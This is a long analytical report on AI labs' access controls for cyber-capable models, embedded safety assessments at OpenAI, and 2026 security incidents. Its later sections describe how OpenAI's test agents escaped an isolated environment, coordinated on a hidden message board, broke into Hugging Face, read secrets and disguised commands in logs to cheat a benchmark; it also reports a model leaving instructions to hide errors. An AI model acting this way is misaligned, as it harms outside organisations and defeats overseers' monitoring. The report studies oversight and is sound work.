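| Misuse found | No figure | Whether it came from liars, thieves or approved users who overstepped |
| Countries excluded | "High-risk jurisdictions", without names | Which countries, and whether the rule follows residence or nationality |

Outsiders know some of the recipients. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks are using GPT-6 Cyber.

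Some of these recipients have produced evidence that others can examine. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, found six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik routers with help from OpenAI's models. MikroTik fixed them, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. ENISA and its sister body CERT-EU reviewed 27 software projects with several companies' models, and the maintainers confirmed 95 percent of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. This is good evidence that vetted defenders benefit. But ENISA is an uncontroversial recipient, and examples like it don't show whether less reputable customers were also admitted.

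Counting members would also miss many people who benefit from the access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that firms such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike may build Daybreak models into security products and managed services. OpenAI also offers GPT-6 Cyber to eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service through Daybreak Red, but OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement who decides which customers are eligible.

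If a security vendor builds the model into its own product, OpenAI has vetted the vendor but may know little about the vendor's 400 clients. The card says companies that use the API "can" attach an identifier for each end user, so this seems to be optional. The identifiers would let OpenAI block one client without cutting off the other 399.

Members can also get access to more powerful models over time. OpenAI plans to extend GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical, to all approved Red customers, some of whom joined when the best Red model was rated only High. It added identity and account security requirements for the new model and blocks API requests from unapproved networks by default. An outsider would have to ask the customers whether OpenAI also reassesses each one's need for a stronger model.

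### Project Glasswing and the April report

OpenAI competes with Google and Anthropic for security customers. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview through its programme, Project Glasswing. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, describes Glasswing as an early-access initiative in which selected partner organisations use the model in secure partner and vendor environments with strong access controls.

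Access here is narrower than Daybreak's. R&D World reported roughly 50 partner organisations, while OpenAI takes applications from individuals. A company can examine 50 partners far more closely than thousands of people. But it may never have vetted the partners' employees or the administrators of each environment itself.

On April 21, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web says the group's members talked in a private Discord channel devoted to unreleased AI models. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

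According to Fortune's (2026) summary of Bloomberg's account, one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. The group used that person's access and guessed where the model was based on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group still had access when Bloomberg published.

SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic also said it had no evidence so far that the access had affected the company. In that statement, it neither confirmed nor denied the group's method or how long the group had had access. Bloomberg's anonymous source said the group did not use Mythos for cyber work, but checking that would require the usage logs.

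If Bloomberg's account is right, stricter vetting of the partner organisations would probably not have kept the group out, because it got in through a contractor's access and an address that people could guess. OpenAI's hardware keys and approved networks would make a similar intrusion harder for somebody with a stolen password, but less so for an insider who already has a key and works on an approved network. In this case, outsiders learned that the access controls had failed only because the intruders were willing to talk to a journalist.

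### Who the gate keeps out

The argument for tighter vetting is that one person wrongly admitted could do enormous damage with a Critical model, while a researcher who is turned away still has other tools. But The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

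This complaint is more serious if one of those open models can build an exploit that Blue refuses to build, because the refusal then delays the defender and barely slows the attacker. If only Astra can build the exploit, the refusal still hinders the defender, but an attacker using an open model can't build it either. The complaint is therefore likely to get stronger as open models improve.

A second objection is about money. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026), a software developer, accepts that restricting access is a practical response to dual-use capability. But he or she argues that it protects companies that can afford "high-tier compliance contracts", while the open-source projects they depend on cannot afford them. Other people can then use their discovery tools to find flaws in independent maintainers' code.

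That is partly unfair to OpenAI, because individuals can apply to both tiers. The company has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other support in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. It used GPT-6 Cyber itself to search the Linux kernel and sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The effort cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA.

But OpenAI has aimed both the $1 billion and a smaller scheme with Amazon at essential services, such as power and water. The Amazon scheme offers up to $25 million in credits, enough for 500 customers at $50,000 each. A volunteer who maintains a compression library in the evenings doesn't obviously qualify for either. Receiving 20 AI-written bug reports from OpenAI also wouldn't give that volunteer access to the model to check them.

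Neither side can show that the present level of vetting is wrong without knowing how many attackers it admits and how many defenders it refuses. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 50 of them are hostile. A fairly loose process that admits 10 percent of the hostile applicants and refuses 5 percent of the rest would let in five attackers and shut out about 500 defenders. A stricter one that admits 2 percent and refuses 25 percent would let in one attacker and shut out about 2,500 defenders. The stricter process would therefore keep out four more attackers and about 2,000 more defenders. That might be worth it for a Critical model, but someone who knows only that "thousands" got in can't make the comparison.

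The most useful figure for the defenders' side would be the refusal rate among applicants with a public record of legitimate work, along with the reasons for each decision and how long it took. The most useful figure for those who want tighter vetting would be the number of approved accounts that OpenAI caught misusing the model, grouped by how the misuse happened. OpenAI should check applicants harder if most of the culprits lied on their applications, but if most used stolen accounts, harder checks would achieve little and lock out more defenders.

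Outsiders could collect some of this evidence themselves. A hundred established open-source maintainers could apply to Daybreak on the same day and publish the outcomes. If OpenAI refused 40, the true refusal rate for people like them would probably be between 30 and 50 percent. Those who were accepted could then run 200 routine red-teaming tasks. If OpenAI's 76.9 percent completion rate applies to their kind of work, Astra should complete about 154, and a result of 120 would show that the rate doesn't apply.

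Testing whether OpenAI approves applicants it should refuse is harder. Researchers would have to apply under false identities with invented clients, which would break OpenAI's terms and possibly the law, so they would need the company's permission first.

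## Can assessors placed inside the lab close the gap?

An assessor working inside OpenAI could find out whom Daybreak admits without using a false identity. She could read a sample of applications, see which ones staff approved, and count how many of the approved accounts the company later banned. Most of the other evidence that outsiders lack is also in the company's records.

### What an assessor can see from inside

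Fenwick, the invented company from earlier, promised to review flagged accounts within 24 hours while its reviewers were nine days behind. An outside tester could send harmful requests for a month without learning of the backlog, but an assessor with access to the review queue would see it on her first morning. She could also read the code that flags accounts to check whether it covers every product, and search the logs for days when it wasn't running. Staff could tell her things that aren't in the logs, such as that everyone ignores one type of alert because it is usually wrong.

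She could also find out things about Astra that a developer with an account can't. For example, she could use OpenAI's traffic records to count stateless requests. The developer can test how the misalignment monitor handles these requests but can't count them without the records.

Some questions are hard to answer even from inside the lab, such as how much misuse the monitor misses. Suppose again that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that the monitor catches 95 percent of those. One request in every 200,000 would then be a harmful one that it missed, so an assessor reading unflagged requests at random would have to read about 200,000 to find each miss. She would do better to start with accounts that OpenAI banned for reasons other than a flag from the monitor, such as a complaint from a victim, and check whether the monitor had flagged their earlier requests. If it had flagged nothing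 for 60 out of 200 such accounts, it would be missing about 30 percent of attackers like these. Her sample would still leave out any attackers that nobody ever noticed.

Without this access, testers have had to take some of a lab's claims on trust. In November 2025, METR, a nonprofit that studies how autonomously AI models can work, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The assessment relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about the model's expected capabilities and the pressures on it during training. An embedded assessor could compare such assertions with the training records.

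Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses too much. A model can do serious harm while its developer is using it internally, and the danger depends on the company's procedures as well as the model. Models also recognise tests, as Apollo found when it had three days of access to Astra. Apollo wants to do embedded work itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, and no test of the final version could have prevented it.

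OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says that since GPT-4 the company has supported outside tests of early checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model still in development. This lets testers examine the model earlier, but not the monitoring around it.

OpenAI tried bringing in outside assessors on a small scale last summer. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system between July 21 and August 11. The researchers saw code and documentation and talked to some of the technical staff. They were escorted on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

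The two researchers found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it has patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose what OpenAI redacted, so readers couldn't tell how much was missing.

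### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to pace the development of frontier models, starting with embedded evaluators. Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators and give them the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for his company on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post in Mowshowitz's newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase* (2026).

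On September 21, several of the researchers behind the three access levels published GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which tried to work out what the pledges should mean in practice. It recommended that companies begin at once with assessments of how they monitor their own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It also called for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate disagreements.

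OpenAI published its own priorities the next day. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports four areas for assessment and seven principles, one of which gives the developer time to fix findings before publication. This delay makes sense for a flaw in a monitor, because publishing the flaw could help someone get round the monitor. But the delay needs a maximum length, or a finding that the company never fixes could stay private forever.

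Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that assessors try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. It also warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

Anthropic made its pledge first but seems to have moved more slowly. In mid-November, 24 Ore's *OpenAI vendos gjashtë vlerësues të Apollo Research brenda kompanisë*, an Albanian report based on TechCrunch, said the idea came from Anthropic and that OpenAI appeared to be the first to act on it. This is weak evidence, and Anthropic may have been negotiating privately, but the press knew of nothing from its pledge comparable to OpenAI's agreements.

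### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs. OpenAI said the assessments would also support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

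The four sets of terms differ considerably. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest account of any one set. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises each assessor's task. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) focuses on the restrictions. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article quotes the terms directly. A dash in the table marks an unconfirmed term.

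| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would anyone detect it? | What misaligned behaviour did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss in its largest reinforcement learning run? | How well do OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? |
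| Team | Six people | — | Staff whom OpenAI has reviewed and approved | Interpretability researchers |
| Length | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, with relevant code, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and misalignment monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety-case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
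| Contact with staff | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | — | Pre-approved researchers, according to Mother Jones | — |
| Payment | — | — | None, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | — |
| Right to publish | Two reports, including the questions Apollo could not assess | Findings, after redaction | One report under Transluce's editorial control, on released models only | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
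| Redaction | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can redact confidential information | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Reward hacking, in Transluce's question, means getting a high score in training or testing without doing the task as intended.

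Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce can't delay a release, but if it disagrees with OpenAI, it can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

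The most serious limit in Transluce's terms is that it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. It will have access to at least one of these. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its overseers, only the board's committee would read about it, not the public. The model that broke into Hugging Face was also unreleased, so findings about a model like that could stay private.

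Goodfire's arrangement is closer to consulting than to outside assessment. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz thinks it looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". This may well make the models safer, but a report written mainly for the developer's engineers does less to help the public judge the developer's claims.

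### How Apollo's pilot will work

Apollo's pilot is the longest with a published length. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will investigate subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control mechanisms. OpenAI has put the work in the form of four claims for Apollo to assess:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their overseers;
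- strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- overseers could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Stated this way, the claims can turn out to be false, which makes them more useful than a general invitation to inspect the lab. No outside tester could investigate the first claim. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, Apollo will see the results of this training, along with the rewards and any available reasoning, and can question intermediate versions of the model.

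Suppose a model made mistakes in 1,000 training tasks, admitted them in 800 and hid them in 200. If the tasks with hidden mistakes earned an average reward of 0.7 and those with admitted mistakes averaged 0.4, training was probably teaching the model to hide its mistakes. Before concluding this, an assessor would have to check that the hidden mistakes hadn't occurred in easier tasks. The concern is realistic, as OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from the user.

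Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, for particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has promised not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will have trouble checking that promise, because it can't read a withheld document to see whether the stated reason was the real one.

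OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be brought in before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to report something about her manager would therefore have to do so with the company's knowledge, which would deter many people.

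Apollo can't directly publish what it learns, even in an approved conversation. It must either establish the fact independently or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal attestation. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor on internal agents was off for a weekend in October, Apollo can look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish the finding if there is one. If those records fall outside the agreed period, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but presumably can't report what the engineer said.

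This rule is reasonable because employees can misremember or know only part of the story, and an attestation makes the company answerable for the statement. But the rule also lets the company keep an embarrassing fact out of the report as long as Apollo can't get the evidence for it.

Apollo's main protection is the right to describe the limits on its own work, which it calls "meta-transparency" and considers an essential part of the pilot. It can say which questions it couldn't assess and how redactions affect its conclusions. This is an improvement on the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose redactions. Readers can start with these disclosures when they judge a report. If OpenAI had withheld half of the logs, for example, Apollo could say so, and readers would know that a finding of no subversion during internal use meant little.

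### Do the agreements cover cyber misuse?

OpenAI says the first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", but most of the plan for releasing Astra concerns what customers can get the model to do.

Apollo's fourth claim has some bearing on the public product, because the misalignment monitor in Astra's deployment also depends on reading the model's reasoning. If Apollo finds that reasoning about subversion would escape detection inside OpenAI, customers have reason to worry too. But knowing whether a monitor could detect such reasoning is not enough to determine how much customer traffic it can stop.

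Transluce will review the kind of evaluations OpenAI relies on in its system cards. If OpenAI selects the decoy test for review, Transluce could explain, for example, why Astra attacked no decoys in that test but carried out supply chain attacks in AISI's. Transluce's findings on released models will be public, subject to redaction, so this agreement is the most likely to help readers of Astra's system card.

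METR's first assessment covers one training run. OpenAI says it has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, to test monitoring. That follows an earlier METR exercise on monitors for misalignment rather than misuse. Goodfire's work on training runs doesn't concern misuse by customers either.

So none of the four is assigned to measure how many harmful cyber requests the misuse monitor misses. Nobody will check how well Astra's refusals hold up against new jailbreaks, whether Daybreak has admitted the wrong people, or why OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were good enough for release. An approved user could misuse Astra throughout Apollo's four months, and Apollo's team would have no reason to look.

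There are legitimate reasons for this, so calling it an evasion would be unfair. Outsiders can test misuse safeguards to some extent with an ordinary account, but they can't test a training run at all. GovAI's researchers, who had no reason to spare OpenAI, also chose three priorities that concern internal use. Assessing misuse would require reading customers' conversations, which raises privacy problems that a study of training data mostly avoids. OpenAI has agreed not to retain some customers' data, so assessors may have no conversations from those customers to read.

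Still, a tester with an ordinary account can't measure the safeguards' miss rate on real traffic. An assessor inside the lab could start with OpenAI's existing records, such as its bans for cyber misuse, the jailbreaks its own red team found and the Daybreak accounts it has withdrawn. A team could learn more about Astra's public safeguards from six weeks with those records than the four present assessments are likely to show.

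### How close is this to an employee's access?

Many safety researchers said the November terms fell well short of what Altman had promised. Transluce, one of the four assessors, agrees on the facts and says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. None of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

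Access to Slack matters for a similar reason. A formal safety document contains what the company decided to write down, while Slack messages might show that two engineers doubted a test result the week before launch. An assessor who can't read the messages would have to hear about those doubts from one of the engineers, and OpenAI chooses whom she may speak to.

Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently dismissed from its safety staff, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators, so he knows the practical difficulties. Mowshowitz, who is less critical, is glad that OpenAI has voluntarily let in four credible partners and hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman promised.

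OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standard yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

The first part of the reply is only partly convincing. No agreed standard defines an employee's access, but by November, GovAI, Apollo and METR had all published detailed proposals. Transluce will document its terms using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions of an evaluation. The lack of an agreed standard for access also doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised. The second part is easier to test. Transluce expects broader and deeper access in a follow-up early in 2027, and anyone will be able to compare the two sets of terms.

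The security risk is a better argument against giving assessors access to OpenAI's Slack. CNA cites a Reuters report that AI companies fear embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Slack would expose far more than safety work, including unreleased products and disputes between colleagues. But OpenAI could grant limited access. An assessor could submit search terms for a particular month, and a lawyer could remove the irrelevant messages before the assessor read the rest.

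"Employee-like" is also a loose term, because a junior engineer and a head of research have very different access. METR's October proposal for an alignment assessment is more precise. In the passage Mother Jones quotes, METR says evaluators would ideally have the codebase and infrastructure access of "an employee studying similar questions", including access to training code and the company's simulation tools. Someone could check this by comparing the evaluators' permissions with such an employee's.

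METR proposed a method for working out the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's actual assessment will be "less expansive" than the proposal. Their agreement covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. For this assessment, OpenAI lists access to checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, but not to the training code or simulation tools.

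METR can examine only one run, so it could miss problems in the others. Suppose OpenAI trains ten models and a dangerous behavior appears in only one, during a smaller run with badly designed rewards. METR could examine the largest run perfectly and never encounter it. Within its one run, though, METR sets its own priorities and can change them as it learns more. This gives OpenAI less control over the result than if it had written a list of tests for METR to carry out.

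### How the agreements compare with a full audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a more ambitious model. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep, secure access to non-public information. The paper's many authors include researchers from Apollo, METR and Transluce, though those organisations don't necessarily endorse it.

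A single audit may be narrow, but Brundage and colleagues want auditing as a whole to cover four kinds of risk: intentional misuse (including cyberattacks), unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to look at the whole company, because testing a model in isolation can miss dangers that come from how the company runs it.

They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify:

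| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company; the conclusions are mainly about a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, with a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
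| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The highest level is so demanding because an auditor has to know that the company's logs are complete. If the company had run a secret model on servers it never mentioned, every log the auditor saw could be genuine and her conclusion would still be wrong.

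The November agreements best fit AAL-1 but have some features of AAL-2. Apollo, METR and Transluce will have the kind of access AAL-2 calls for. They will see far more than testers usually do before a release, including raw reasoning or training records, and can run their own analyses instead of relying on OpenAI's summaries. But OpenAI still decides which models, records and people they can access, and Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation for anything it learned only in conversation.

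The agreements fall furthest short of AAL-2 in breadth. Even together, they concentrate on unintended behaviour, one of the paper's four kinds of risk. They include no review of whether OpenAI followed its own Preparedness Framework when it released Astra, although evaluating a company against its stated policies is half of what Brundage and colleagues mean by an audit. Adding a compliance review and a misuse assessment would probably bring the programme closer to AAL-2 than giving the present assessors more checkpoints.

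The paper also recommends that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold, and expire when those conditions change. AISI was publishing tests of Astra's successor by December 1, less than three months after Astra's launch. Apollo's pilot will last longer than that, so its reports may describe models that OpenAI has since replaced. GovAI's quarterly reports would reduce this problem, and so would automatic checks that run whenever OpenAI changes its monitoring.

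Independence is harder to arrange than access, because the company being checked usually pays the auditor and can shop around for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that prevent this, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want urgent work on payment arrangements that depend less on the company being audited.

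OpenAI has adopted some of this. Its November protocols cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution. But OpenAI negotiated different terms with each assessor, so a reader can't easily tell whether one got less access because it had a narrower question or because it negotiated less well. OpenAI also approves the members of Transluce's team. Screening them for security risks and conflicts of interest is sensible, but OpenAI could also use this veto to keep out critics.

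Goodfire's position shows why disclosure should cover more than fees. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but readers of a Goodfire report on OpenAI should still know that OpenAI is a possible buyer.

Transluce avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment. It still depends on OpenAI for computing, workspace and permission to return. The terms of the broader assessment it hopes to begin in early 2027 are not yet final.

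## Where has practice departed from the stated plan, and how did outsiders learn of it?

Before OpenAI agreed to let assessors in, outsiders had learned a good deal about its practice from incidents. During 2026, models from several developers got into the systems of real organisations, mostly during testing. The table gives the dates of four of these cases.

| Case | When it happened | When outsiders heard | Delay | Who disclosed it |
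|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | July 30 (the public) | 91 to 120 days after the earliest tests | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents use strangers' accounts to post files on Hugging Face | May 26 | August 26 at the latest (the public) | Up to 92 days | OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent's activity on an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | September 10 (the Australian government) | 84 days | — |
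| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 16 (the break-in); July 21 (OpenAI's part in it) | 5 and 10 days after it began | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

Google and Meta models also got into real companies' systems during tests by Irregular, the security firm that tested Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said in August that every major AI lab had recently reported cyber incidents.

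Each delay includes both the time the company took to notice and the time it then took to tell anyone. Only the Hugging Face case has a public record detailed enough to separate the two.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The break-in happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the test without its cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability and relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet.

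The agents could still reach an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They used it to leave messages for one another, then found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. They used these and weaknesses in the company's own systems to run commands on its production servers, copy four private code repositories and take credentials for several internal services.

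Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's written plan barely covered the research model. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for a Critical model, and in July OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. The framework also calls for misalignment safeguards in "large-scale internal deployment", but only a few staff used this model. Unless the critics were right that the model already met the Critical definition, OpenAI could have followed its framework fully and its agents could still have gotten into Hugging Face's systems.

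OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out:

- On May 26, agents in training got onto the internet through the package service. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
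- On July 5, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it with some of the flaws closed, and resumed cyber tests on July 7.

The agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. Responders had known about the message board since June 27, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of it when they dealt with the July 5 compromise. Testing a model or a classifier would not have revealed this failure to share information within the company.

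Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and told law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe.

On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged a separate attack, this time on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. The rule OpenAI described in August would have allowed 30 minutes. During the delay, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's storage.

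OpenAI staff found credentials for Hugging Face among the files the agents had left behind. They called Hugging Face on July 20, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same break-in. OpenAI discovered its own role a week after the break-in ended, while looking into something else. Hugging Face already had the address of OpenAI's package service in its records, so it might have identified the source without OpenAI's help.

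OpenAI has since said that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. Its technical report supports this, but adds that a model from the same family as Astra, with different final training, took part in the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems. *Path to Astra* repeats that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, but does not mention the related model's part in the July 19 attack.

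### What the outside investigators established

OpenAI let three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, examine the agents' records. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. This investigation was separate from the summer pilot in which METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring.

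The researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company gave them two days at the end of July, then invited them back for two in early August and two in mid-August. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

They received the contents of the main message board, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

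The return visits improved the evidence. At first, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196, found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. This check was useful even if OpenAI acted in good faith, because a company can unintentionally distort an investigation by searching for the wrong terms.

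About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined mainly because they thought it would help the group cheat.

The investigators also gave a different account of the agents' motive. OpenAI's report describes agents trying to find solutions online, and Fortune (2026) had reported that they wanted answers from Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how ExploitGym generates the codes that prove success. But the agents believed that a second check would disqualify any agent that had got its code the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had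 not implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted the codes on the first day.

The remedy depends on the motive. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them. Removing impossible tasks might have helped more, because OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

The two reports are hard to reconcile on one point. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of their set, in which an agent appeared to run one command while it actually ran another. These experiments were small and obvious, and the agents' preparations for them remained visible in the transcripts. OpenAI may have meant different attempts or different logs. Misalignment monitors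 depend on records of what agents do, so it would be useful to know whether agents can falsify those records.

### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. That period excluded the warning signs in May and the July 19 attack. The researchers did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated itself, or whether its planned fixes would be enough. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not confirm its claims.

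OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It let the researchers quote at most 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning word for word, so they paraphrased others. They say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cases they note. They also admit that, while drafting, they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in. This affected some of their editorial decisions, though they stand by their findings.

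A bigger weakness is that people read only a small part of the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch the model lying, but they could not rule out that it had. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as saying the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident". The number of messages is easier to trust than the account of the attacking agents' goals, which depends much more on the model's interpretation.

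The Decoder reports that METR itself thinks a full investigation should go further, tracing such behaviour to its causes in training and judging whether the developer's countermeasures would address them. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months and a narrower investigation can give the public basic facts sooner.

### Would the production safeguards have prevented it?

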